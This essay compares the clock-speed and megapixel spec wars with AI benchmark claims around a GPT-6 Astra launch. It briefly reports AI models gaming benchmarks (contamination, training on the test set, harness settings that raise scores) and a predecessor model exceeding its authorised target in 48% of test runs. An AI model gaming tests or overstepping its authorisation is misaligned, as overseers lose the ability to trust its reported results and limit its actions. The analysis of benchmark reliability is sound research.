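# What past technology spec wars predict about AI capability claims

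## What a spec war is, and how past ones could predict anything

A spec war is a period in which rival makers compete mainly by raising one published number. A spec, short for specification, is any measurable property of a product that its maker publishes, such as a camera's megapixels or a quantum computer's qubits (basic units of information). The chipmakers Intel and AMD fought the best-known spec war around 2000 over clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Both wanted to be first to one gigahertz, a billion cycles per second. Diefendorff (2000), in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*, reports that Intel moved its announcement forward by several months but still lost by two days.

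In November 2000, Intel launched the Pentium 4 at 1.4 and 1.5 gigahertz (Intel, 2000). In lots of a thousand, the slower chip cost $644 and the faster one $819, so buyers paid 27% more for 7% more clock speed. A comparable AI launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new model it called the most intelligent in the world. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed forty rows of test scores under nine headings. The scores included 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

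The two launches are less alike than they look. Intel's press release gave the chip's results on SPEC CPU2000, a standard set of test programs, as well as its speed in gigahertz. OpenAI's table includes tests on which Astra scored lower than a competitor. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic. Much of the argument over whether AI is in a spec war is about how much differences like these matter.

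### Proxies, and why they wear out

People who buy processors want their programs to run fast. Clock speed was a proxy for that, meaning a number people used in place of what buyers cared about. It was an imperfect proxy from the start, because two computers whose processors ran at the same clock speed could perform quite differently, as Museums Victoria points out in a short history of the "megahertz myth".

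Clock speed is also an input metric, a number describing what went into a product. So is an AI model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the focus on parameter counts reminded him of "the gigahertz race in chips", VentureBeat reported. Leading AI companies now mostly keep their parameter counts secret and compete on output metrics, numbers describing what a product did on a test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing products or AI models.

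An output metric is closer to what the buyer wants. A chip can run at 1.5 gigahertz and still be slow, whereas a model that scores 100% on a hacking test did carry out the hacks. But output metrics can also mislead, for example through contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data and the model can recall what it should work out. OpenAI was concerned enough about this to build a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, though the newer tasks may simply be harder.

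Test conditions, such as the attempts allowed, the tools and the computing budget, are another source of trouble. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two results for the same model on the organisation's puzzle games. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model that controls what it remembers between moves), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's launch post led with 99.9% and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote.

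Six of the forty rows are under the heading "Alignment", which roughly means whether a model acts as people intend. They support safety claims, meaning claims that a model rarely or never does some harmful thing, or that its risk is low. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time. AI companies report their tests of a model, including safety tests, more fully in a document called a system card.

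Decoupling happens when a proxy starts out good but its link to the performance it stood for weakens. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, partly in reference to central banks and as a joke, that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Takeda and Ueda). Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved predictably with the rest of the economy. They set targets for those measures, then watched the relationship break down worst for the ones they had picked. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem earlier, and argues that some forms of it are unavoidable because of what metrics are.

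A correction is any event that repairs, replaces or discredits a misleading number, such as a better test, a lawsuit or a rival's demonstration on stage.

### Six expectations from past cases

Past spec wars, especially the one over clock speed, suggest a rough pattern. Applied to AI, that pattern gives six predictions, any of which could be wrong.

1. The number is simple and under the seller's control. The market research firm IDC, in ITBusiness.ca's *Is Megahertz Enough*, explained that PC buyers liked clock speed because everyone understood it and a higher figure seemed to mean a better machine. Intel could raise it by design. A forty-row table is hardly simple, and outsiders wrote many of the tests in OpenAI's. But OpenAI chose the rows, and eight of them bear the label "internal".

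2. Makers give up unmeasured qualities to raise it. According to bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time*, Intel's engineers had instructions to make the Pentium 4 "faster, rather than necessarily better". The same temptation exists in AI. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan recalls an early case (Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release*): when OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions, its benchmark scores fell while people preferred its answers. A company chasing only the scores would have skipped that training.

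3. The rival who loses on the number attacks it first. AMD did much to debunk the megahertz myth, and Apple's Steve Jobs mocked it on stage in July 2001, when Apple's fastest chips ran at about half the clock speed of Intel's. In AI the low scorer has been OpenAI. After GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the company blamed the harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Self-interest did not make the complaint wrong. Two changed settings took the model from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

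4. The replacement is a composite, and people dispute it in turn. Chipmakers tried one in 1996 with the PR Rating, which labelled a chip with the Pentium clock speed it supposedly matched. IDC's verdict was that it confused buyers and never won wide acceptance. The research group Epoch AI now blends thirty-nine AI benchmarks into one Epoch Capabilities Index, and the objections have arrived. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the gaps between scores on such an index come from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ points, so that equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability.

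5. Outside correction comes late. This needs care, because information about the Pentium 4 came early: at launch AnandTech reported that the chip "still isn't cutting it in today's benchmarks". What came late was any change in how Intel advertised, which took until about 2005. With Astra, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses, ARC Prize published the 62.7% and the 99.9% on launch day. So "late" has to mean late in changing what sellers promote and buyers believe.

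6. The number goes on selling after experts drop it. Intel (2001) put "2 GHz" in the headline of its next big launch and called it a milestone, nine months after the first reviews. IDC found buyers still relying on clock speed while the industry increasingly knew better. In AI, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks, and Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks*, a review of about a hundred critical studies, finds benchmarks taking on a larger part in regulation all the same.

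### Marketing numbers or a real ability?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains the critics' concern about AI scores in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. A benchmark needs answers that a program can check, and so does reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Company teams can therefore use any benchmark as a pattern for practice exercises, and they train the model on these until it becomes very good at those tasks but perhaps not at similar ones. "Training on the test set is a new art form," Karpathy writes. He asks what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have artificial general intelligence (AGI).

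Other critics complain that the scores are hard to compare. Four large companies released models in the same week as GPT-6 Astra, and Marie (2026) writes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first for coding agents. Marie does not believe that ranking, and the companies had published too little about their prompts, tools and methods for anyone to compare the scores. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) adds that models that do well on earlier ARC-AGI tests do not necessarily do well on LMArena, where people vote on answers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because votes are also only a proxy for capability.

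The opposite camp points out that benchmark scores tend to agree with each other. Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. We would expect much less agreement if each score had been invented separately for marketing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* puts models on a single scale and finds that progress at the frontier sped up almost twofold from around March 2024, but warns that its scale inherits the flaws of the underlying benchmarks. Some in this camp also argue that scores can understate a model's ability. OpenAI argued that a generic harness had hidden what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on ARC-AGI-3, and the model had by then solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

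Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possible reasons why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to train each one. The scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch found a hint of the contingent world. The main component of the data accounts for about half the variation. The next one picked out Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at multi-step computer tasks and less so at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the skill did not fully carry over to other tasks.

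In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of a set of benchmarks, four of which imitated paid work. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and the four work-like tests did not form a group of their own. But a model's release date explained half of that factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so nearly any two tests will agree if the sample covers enough years. The same was largely true of processors in the 1990s, when clock speed and real performance rose together, but clock speed was a less reliable guide for buyers comparing two chips from the same year. Zhu also tried predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. Several factors predicted slightly better than a single index with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with another family of methods. The benchmarks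 may therefore measure more than one ability, but these results don't show how much the additional abilities matter.

Both camps may be partly right. In 2024 Chan advised trusting large gaps between models and ignoring gaps of under one percentage point. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, expect scores on work-like tests to rise with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole job. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", meaning that they are flawed but still drove the field forward. Benchmarks have also embarrassed the field, which pure marketing numbers would not have done. In 1987 a US defence agency's speech-recognition benchmark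 showed the leading AI systems failing to beat simple statistical methods, and funding dried up.

### What the evidence can show

Case histories show how a spec became misleading and the order in which events happened. They suggest causes but rarely establish them, because other things in the market were changing at the same time. A controlled experiment can establish a cause. ARC Prize changed the harness while keeping the model, games and effort setting fixed, and the score moved by 36 points. Price data record what people paid for one more unit of the spec. The extra $175 for a faster Intel chip is a small example, but it doesn't show whether buyers were fooled or needed the speed.

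An audit repeats a test or inspects its questions, so it can catch a false number, but a correct number may still be irrelevant to buyers. To find out whether it is relevant, researchers have to watch people work with the product in a field study. That takes time, and an AI product has often been replaced before the results come out. Enforcement records, meaning rulings and fines from courts and regulators, are based on the strictest proof. However, officials choose which cases to bring, so a short list of fines may only mean that few cases were investigated.

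All six kinds of evidence share a weakness when they come from famous spec wars. People wrote the history of the megahertz myth because clock speed misled buyers, while headline numbers that worked well get little attention. SPEC CPU, the benchmark Intel quoted in 2000, may be one that worked. AMD's *SPEC CPU 2026 and the Value of Open, Trusted Performance Measurement* (2026) describes server buyers still writing it into bid requirements. AMD sells processors for those servers and likes the test, so its praise should count for less. Still, a benchmark that buyers have used for a quarter of a century does not fit the usual story of a misleading number.

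Suppose that out of twenty headline numbers two went bad, or that eighteen did. The books would cover the bad ones in both cases, and a reader who counted from the books would get a failure rate of 100%. What past cases can offer is the chance of seeing some sign, S, given that a number failed. A forecaster wants the reverse, the chance of failure given the sign, and Bayes' rule requires two more quantities to get there:

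$$P(\text{fail}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})}{P(S\mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})+P(S\mid \text{works})\,P(\text{works})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one number in five fails and the sign appears around every failure. Seeing the sign then raises the chance of failure from 20% to only 24% if it also appears around 80% of the numbers that work, but to 56% if it appears around 20% of them.

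So some of the six expectations are more informative than others. Sellers like simple numbers whether or not the numbers are any good, and losing rivals complain even about fair tests, so finding either in AI would prove little. Evidence that companies had sacrificed something users value to raise a score would count for far more, because companies have less to gain from doing so when the score tracks what buyers get. Selection also affects the AI evidence. Epoch suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them, which would make the visible tests a skewed sample of all tests.

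## Clock speed: performance tests and price data

A processor works in time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a fixed rate, and one tick is a clock cycle. In each cycle the chip completes some amount of work, which engineers count in instructions, the elementary operations (add two numbers, fetch a value from memory) that make up a program. The time a program takes depends on three quantities:

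$$\text{run time}=\frac{\text{instructions}}{\text{instructions per cycle}\times\text{frequency}}$$

At a clock speed (also called frequency) of 1 gigahertz, a chip that completes one instruction per cycle runs a program of 3 billion instructions in 3 seconds. At 1.5 gigahertz, the program takes 2 seconds, provided the chip still completes one instruction per cycle.

According to the IDC analysis on ITBusiness.ca, early PC processors had similar internal designs and did about the same work per cycle, so the chip with more megahertz was faster. Clock speed became a less reliable guide from the mid-1980s, as designers found other ways to speed chips up. By the time PC processors passed 3,000 megahertz, they had 600 times the clock speed of the first ones, but programs did not run 600 times faster.

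### What a longer pipeline costs

The Pentium 4 broke the link in the opposite direction by raising frequency while reducing the work done per cycle. A modern processor handles instructions on a pipeline, which works like an assembly line, with each instruction moving forward one stage per cycle. The cycle has to last long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so splitting the same work into more and smaller stages lets the clock tick faster. In *Intel Pentium 4 1.4GHz & 1.5GHz*, AnandTech's launch review, Shimpi (2000) counted 10 stages in the Pentium III and 20 in the Pentium 4.

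A long line slows the chip little while it stays full, because finished instructions keep coming off the end, but it loses time when it has to empty. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the chip has not yet computed. The processor predicts which way the branch will go and starts work on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction is wrong, it discards that work and goes back to the first stage, which takes about 10 cycles on a Pentium III and 20 on a Pentium 4. That is about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on a 1-gigahertz Pentium III and 13.3 on a 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4.

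Intel's engineers knew this and worked to limit the damage. In early 2001, Hinton, Sager and colleagues reported in *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor* that a better guessing circuit had cut wrong guesses by about a third. Taken together, these figures mean that the time lost to wrong guesses fell by only about 11%, on a chip whose clock ran 50% faster. Waiting for data from main memory also limits the gain, because memory does not speed up with the processor. The engineers wrote that a 50% increase in frequency might bring only 30% more performance. In that case the chip would do about 13% less work per cycle (1.3 divided by 1.5 is 0.87) but still be 30% faster overall.

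The bargain could also turn out worse. Suppose a 1.5 gigahertz Pentium 4 only matches a 1 gigahertz Pentium III on some task. Both chips run the same program, so the instruction counts cancel, and equal run times mean that

$$\text{IPC}_{\text{P4}}\times 1.5=\text{IPC}_{\text{PIII}}\times 1.0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{IPC}_{\text{P4}}}{\text{IPC}_{\text{PIII}}}=\frac{1.0}{1.5}=\frac{2}{3}$$

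where IPC stands for instructions per cycle. The newer chip then does two thirds as much per cycle, and the whole of its extra clock speed goes into making up the loss.

### The November 2000 reviews

Shimpi found something similar on SYSMark 2000, a test built from office programs. The 1.5 gigahertz Pentium 4 scored three points below a 1 gigahertz Pentium III with the same kind of memory. The same Pentium III did much better still with cheaper, ordinary memory, and Shimpi concluded that the new chip would often be a downgrade for home and office users. On a test of demanding professional software, the 1.5 gigahertz Pentium 4 barely beat a 1 gigahertz Athlon, AMD's rival processor, which cost almost half as much.

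The Pentium 4 also won some tests. It led by 12% in the game Quake III Arena, so it was the right choice for a buyer who mostly played that game. Shimpi attributed the lead mainly to the chip's faster connection to the rest of the computer. On Linpack, a test of heavy arithmetic, the Pentium 4 was 75% faster than the best AMD system once the data grew too large for the chip's own memory. It was also slightly ahead in one of the professional graphics tests.

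Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Pentium 4 Processor* came closer to a controlled experiment. The reviewer slowed a Pentium 4 to 1 gigahertz and ran it against a Pentium III at the same speed, so that the comparison measured only the work done per cycle. The Pentium 4 lost every test except Quake 3 and video encoding. It did worse when slowed to 1.2 gigahertz and tested against an Athlon. But the reviewer expected rising clock speeds to make up the difference soon, since the Pentium 4 had plenty of room to speed up and the Pentium III was near its limit.

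Earlier chips had supported that expectation. In December 1999, Linley Gwennap argued in his farewell editorial for the trade journal Microprocessor Report that chips built for high frequency ("Speed Demons") kept beating chips built to do more per cycle ("Brainiacs"). IBM's 200 megahertz Power3, a Brainiac, delivered a third of the performance of a 700 megahertz Alpha on a standard integer test. The Alpha did slightly less per cycle but ran three and a half times as many cycles per second. AMD's K5, also a Brainiac, had flopped, and AMD then hired Alpha designers.

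The Pentium 4 is weaker evidence of a company making a product worse to raise a number than the usual account suggests. Intel had a sound engineering reason to chase frequency and a commercial one, which Gwennap summed up as "megahertz sell". The design record doesn't show which reason mattered more, but it does show that both favored higher frequency. Nobody at Intel had to choose between clock speed and what looked like the better chip until the trade-off became severe.

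### Rivals attack the number

Companies whose chips had lower clock speeds had been trying to replace the number for years. In February 1996 AMD, Cyrix, IBM and SGS-Thomson, which all sold Intel-compatible chips, introduced the P-rating, or PR rating. In its announcement, IBM compared megahertz to a car engine's revolutions per minute and said drivers care about how fast the car goes. A chip's rating was a Pentium speed. To determine it, the maker ran Winstone 96, a test made of 13 common programs such as Word and Excel, first on Pentiums and then on its own chip in a standard machine.

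The rating could be accurate for the programs in the test, but it was less reliable for others. Microprocessor Report ran Winstone 96 in its own laboratory and found that a Cyrix chip running at 133 megahertz beat a 166 megahertz Pentium by 5%. *AMD, Cyrix Lag on FP, MMX Performance* (Slater, 1997) describes extensive tests by PC Magazine's laboratory in which the AMD and Cyrix chips did well on business software. On programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions, as in 3D graphics) or in Intel's multimedia instructions, they were much slower than the Pentium II and sometimes slower than older Pentiums.

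The chip used for comparison also changed. Cyrix rated its first 6x86 chips against the original Pentium, the next version against the Pentium MMX, and the fastest grade of that version against the Pentium II. IDC also blamed the way companies awarded the ratings. Each vendor rated its own chips, with no outside check and without fully disclosing the tests.

Apple's attack on clock speed was simpler and much better remembered. On 18 July 2001, Steve Jobs showed a new Power Mac with an 867 megahertz G4 processor finishing a task in Adobe Photoshop in 45 seconds. A PC with a 1.7 gigahertz Pentium 4 took 82 seconds. At those clock speeds, the G4 used about 39 billion cycles and the Pentium 4 about 139 billion, or 3.6 times as many. Jobs called the belief in clock speed "the megahertz myth", and Apple's head of hardware attributed the result to pipeline length, which was seven stages in the G4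 and twenty in the Pentium 4.

The demonstration proves that a chip with half the clock speed can win, but it is poor evidence that the G4 was generally faster, because Apple chose the task. Apple's press release (Apple, 2001) gives a best case of 83% faster for a more expensive model with two 800 megahertz processors, "based on commonly used operations" in Photoshop. A single processor was about that much faster on stage, so the stage task probably favored the G4. Pipeline length can't account for the whole gap either. The two chips used different instruction sets and did not run the same list of instructions, so the top line of the formula no longer cancels. By the following year, the G4 was well behind PCs, even in Photoshop, in tests discussed in OSNews' *Benchmark Duel Mac vs PC Round II*.

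AMD went back to ratings in October 2001 with the Athlon XP. Shimpi (2001), in *AMD's Athlon XP*, lists the first four models:

| Model number | Actual clock speed | Price in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 1800+ | 1.53 GHz | $252 |
| 1700+ | 1.47 GHz | $190 |
| 1600+ | 1.40 GHz | $160 |
| 1500+ | 1.33 GHz | $130 |

AMD based the model numbers on overall performance in 14 independent programs and games. The numbers rise by 100 for every 67 megahertz, a more regular pattern than 14 separate tests would be likely to produce without some smoothing. Internet News' *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon* explains that the numbers officially compared the chip with older Athlons. Shimpi did not believe this, and wrote that AMD wanted people to see "1800+" and think of a 1.8 gigahertz Pentium 4.

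If that was the aim, AMD's numbers were modest. An older 1.4 gigahertz Athlon was already competitive with a 2 gigahertz Pentium 4, so Shimpi thought the company could have claimed more. Kevin Krewell, an analyst quoted in eWeek's *AMD Rolls Out Athlon XP* (2001), still ranked Intel's 2 gigahertz chip first.

AMD was right that clock speed misled people, but its remedy was a model number that it controlled, and it made the true clock speed harder to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters*, a motherboard maker that wanted AMD's approval had to show the model number on its start-up screen and leave out the true clock speed.

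### Heat ends the race

Heat, rather than Apple or AMD, stopped Intel. A transistor releases a little heat each time it switches, so a chip that switches more often runs hotter, especially if the higher speed needs a higher voltage. By Shimpi's figures, a 1 gigahertz Pentium III gave off 33 watts and a 1.5 gigahertz Pentium 4 gave off 52. Gwennap had warned in 1999 that Speed Demons burn more power, though he considered it a problem for portable computers.

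*The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004) describes how Intel lengthened the pipeline again for the 2004 version of the chip to reach frequencies the original design could not. Singer's *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* (2004) reported that Intel cancelled two later single-processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in May 2004. In July, Intel delayed a 4 gigahertz Pentium 4 from the end of the year to early 2005. In October it cancelled that chip too, settled for a top speed of 3.8 gigahertz and promised to increase the on-chip memory from 1 to 2 megabytes instead, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004).

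Intel's spokesman gave no specific reason at the time, but chief executive Craig Barrett explained the decision a few days later in an interview with Gibson (2004), *Intel's Barrett*. The world had been "blasting along in the gigahertz war", Barrett said, but nobody could keep running more transistors faster because the heat became too great. People inside Intel called the change of course "the right-hand turn". From then on, the company would put two or more processors, called cores, on each chip and run them more slowly. London (2004), in the Financial Times report *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, adds that memory could no longer supply data fast enough, so many of the extra cycles were wasted.

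Intel kept raising clock speeds for more than three years after Apple's demonstration, and changed direction when heat made further increases difficult. Pressure from AMD's chips probably contributed to the change, but if the heat problem had arrived five years later, the race could easily have lasted five years longer.

### What chip prices recorded after 2004

*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) uses Intel's price lists for 1999 to 2013 to examine how clock speed and performance diverged over a longer period than a chip review covers. The paper was written to explain why the US producer price index showed processor prices falling by nearly half each year in the early 2000s and then hardly falling at all, although the chips kept improving quickly.

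The official price index missed improvements in chips partly because Intel changed its pricing. The index followed the price of the same chip from one period to the next, which worked while Intel cut the price of old chips whenever better ones came out. Intel cut the price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but by 2012 it was doing so for only about one model in ten. New chips offered more performance at the old price, so following existing chips no longer captured the improvement.

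The economists therefore used hedonic regression, a method that estimates how price varies with quality and treats whatever change is left over as a true change in price. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

$$\ln P_{i,t}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln(\text{SPEC}_{i})+\delta D_{t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $P$ is the price of chip $i$ in year $t$, SPEC is its score on the standard test programs, $D$ equals 1 in the second year and 0 in the first, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\delta$ measures how much prices changed for chips of equal performance. It was −0.895 between 2000 and 2001. Since $e^{-0.895}$ is about 0.41, a given level of performance cost roughly 59% less after one year.

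Then they reran the regression with seven technical characteristics in place of the SPEC score: clock speed, number of cores, number of threads (streams of instructions the chip can handle at once), on-chip memory, power, the size of the smallest circuit features, and whether the chip included graphics. If a spec sheet describes a chip as well as a performance test does, the two versions should give similar answers, and until 2004 they roughly did. The table shows Byrne and colleagues' estimates of the average yearly price change, based on each chip's price at launch.

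| How quality was measured | 2000–04 | 2004–08 | 2008–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC performance score | −52% | −37% | −43% |
| Technical characteristics | −43% | −1% | −21% |
| Official index (same chip over time) | −48% | −29% | −8% |

Compounded over the four years from 2004 to 2008, a 37% yearly decline cuts the price of a unit of performance by 84%, while a 1% yearly decline cuts it by 4%. Someone judging by the spec sheet would have concluded that progress in processors had nearly stopped.

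The reason is clock speed. Among the chips with SPEC scores, average clock speed rose from 2.07 gigahertz in 2000–04 to 2.86 in 2005–08, but only to 3.00 in 2009–13. Average SPEC performance kept growing by about 32% a year from 2000 to 2013, down from 60% a year in the 1990s. Byrne and colleagues calculated the path of chip quality implied by the technical characteristics and found that it closely resembled the path of clock speed, even though the regression included six other characteristics. They argue that the result can be right only if chips barely improved for a decade after 2003 or the market put no value on the improvement.

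The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Only 184 of Intel's 373 desktop models had SPEC scores, and these were the more expensive ones, although prices in the two groups fell at similar rates. Some of the yearly regressions use very few chips, with only 11 for 2003–04. When the economists included the prices of older chips as well as new ones, the two measures still diverged after 2004, but by less, at 33% a year against 16% in 2004–08 and 22% against 13% after that. They distrust this version because Intel may have been giving unpublished discounts on older models.

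### Why a test score outlasted a spec

The formula at the start explains why the spec sheet failed. When Intel stopped raising frequency, it shortened run time in other ways, by designing cores that did more per cycle and putting several of them on one chip. A spec sheet lists the number of cores but not the instructions per cycle. A test that times a program captures both improvements, even if nobody knows where they came from. This is the main advantage of an output metric, since an input metric stays reliable only while makers keep improving the product through that input.

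The best objection comes from *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018), which used a textbook model of how processors work and found that a small set of chip characteristics explains 99% of the variation between processors on common performance tests. The right inputs, combined correctly, can therefore predict output almost perfectly. But Flamm needed the test scores to establish that. A buyer in 2001 had only one input, clock speed, and no model. This suggests that the mistake was relying on one input, and that people need a good output test to know which inputs to trust.

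Government statisticians ended up using both performance tests and price data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes a method in which a computer procedure chooses the technical characteristics that best predict prices. The PassMark performance test always stays in the model because, according to the agency, such tests can capture improvements the other characteristics miss. In the first run, the procedure picked the number of cores and the number of threads but not clock speed, which was also a candidate.

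Output metrics have weaknesses too. The P-rating was an output metric, and it failed because the office programs in Winstone were narrower than what people did with their computers. SPEC scores depend on the compiler, the software that turns a program's text into instructions for a particular chip. At a trade show in November 2000, Shimpi heard that reviewers were receiving ready-made copies of SPEC CPU2000 tuned only for the Pentium 4, which would have made the Athlon look worse than it was. The SPEC consortium has rules about such settings, and buyers later sued Intel over Pentium 4 benchmarks. A few months after launch, *The Pentium 4 Processor* (2001), in Intel's own journal, credited the chip with the world's highest integer performance, although Shimpi's tests had shown it struggling with integer work.

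### What prices cannot say about beliefs

Some of the same price data could be read as evidence that buyers fell for the megahertz myth. In 2000–01, at the height of the race, a chip that scored 10% higher on SPEC cost only about 10% more. By 2003–04 it cost about 31% more, which could mean that buyers paid for megahertz first and learned to pay for performance later. Technical characteristics also explain about three quarters of the variation in price between chips, while SPEC scores explain about half, so buyers may have been choosing chips by their listed specifications.

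The data don't support that reading. The prices are Intel's list prices for lots of a thousand, so they show what Intel asked computer makers to pay and only indirectly reflect what retail buyers thought. Byrne and colleagues cite a warning against treating such coefficients as measures of what buyers value. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, found that once a regression for late 2017 included cores, threads and on-chip memory, a higher PassMark score went with a slightly lower price. Performance rises with the features that produce it, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects on price, and the result isn't evidence that buyers disliked speed.

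Buyers could pay a steep premium for the fastest Pentium 4 without believing the megahertz myth, because a higher clock speed does mean a faster chip within one family, and top models usually cost much more. Even after AMD stopped labeling its chips by clock speed, it charged 33% more for the 1800+ than for the 1700+, whose clock speed was 4% lower.

Industry analysts also disagreed about who cared about clock speed. Tony Massimini of Semico Research told eWeek that consumers like a short message and that every advertisement touted clock speed. Roger Kay of IDC told the same reporter that consumers might not care much, but that computer makers cared a lot. If Kay was right, clock speed mattered before shoppers saw it, because it influenced which chips computer makers chose. IBM and Gateway had both said in the previous two months that they were phasing out AMD's Athlon in favour of the Pentium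 4. Price lists are consistent with both accounts. Telling them apart would have required showing buyers two computers that differed only in the clock speed on the label and recording which one they chose.

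## Megapixels: experiments with viewers and buyers

Psychologists ran a similar experiment on camera buyers. Engineers separately tested whether people gave higher ratings to pictures from cameras with more pixels.

A camera's sensor is a grid of tiny light detectors called pixels, and a megapixel is a million of them. A sensor with 4,000 pixels across and 3,000 down has 12 megapixels. The count limits how much detail a photo can hold, though a poor lens or a shaky hand can leave the photo with much less. Megapixels also increase faster than detail. Doubling them gives only about 1.41 times as many pixels along each edge, so a camera needs four times the megapixels to record lines half as wide.

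Prints and screens set a second limit on how many megapixels are useful. A high-definition (HD) screen has about 2 million pixels and a 4K screen about 8 million. In Reviewed's *Do Megapixels Matter Anymore?* (2008), Canon spokesman Rudy Winston said two megapixels were enough for a 4 by 6 inch print, six for 8 by 10, and eight to ten for 13 by 19. Most makers were by then selling pocket cameras with 12 to 14, which Winston called "overkill."

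### Smaller pixels and noise

Squeezing more pixels onto the same sensor makes each one smaller, and a smaller pixel catches less light. That matters because light arrives as separate particles, photons, at random moments. A pixel that collects N photons on average will collect a few more in one exposure and a few less in the next, and the typical deviation is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), meaning the size of the measurement divided by the size of its random error, is therefore

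$$\text{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt N}=\sqrt N$$

*How to decrease photon noise*, a post on a photography blog, describes a sensor whose pixels each convert light into 40,000 electrons in one second. The random error is 200 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also 200. If the same sensor had four times as many pixels, each would catch a quarter of the light and count 10,000 electrons with an error of 100, halving the ratio to 100. The error appears in the photo as colored speckles, which are worst indoors and at night because each pixel collects few electrons to begin with.

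Many photographers concluded that more megapixels meant worse pictures. Lensrentals' *Sensor Size Matters* (2012) claimed that pixel size, not sensor size, had a huge effect on noise. That is true of a single pixel, but people look at whole photos. If software combines each block of four small pixels, their signals add up to 40,000 electrons. Their random errors partly cancel, because independent errors add as squares, so the total error is √(4 × 100²) = 200. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 200, the same as the large pixel's.

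Real cameras fall a little short of this, because the electronics add a small error every time they read a pixel. If that error is r electrons, and k pixels together collect N electrons, then

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+k\,r^2}}$$

Suppose the read noise r is 3 electrons per pixel. With 40,000 electrons of signal, one large pixel and four merged small ones both have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 200. In a dark scene with only 40 electrons, the ratio is 5.7 for the large pixel, 4.6 for the four merged pixels and 2.3 for a single small pixel. Merging recovers nearly all of the loss from using smaller pixels in good light, and about two thirds of it in the dark.

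Comparisons of real cameras mostly agree that, at the same print size, more megapixels add detail without adding noise. According to DSLRBodies' *More Pixels are Your Friend*, 11-inch-wide prints from 16 and 36 megapixel cameras with the same sensor size should show no difference in noise, and the 36 megapixel print usually looks sharper. RedShark News' *Low resolution sensors are not better in low light* describes a test by the review site DPReview of two Sony cameras, one with 12 megapixels and one with 61. At the same print size, the noise was very similar and the 61 megapixel camera showed more detail. Fstoppers' *Pixel Pitch* attributes the myth that more megapixels mean more noise to people who zoom in until one image pixel fills one screen pixel, and so compare differently sized pieces of the two photos.

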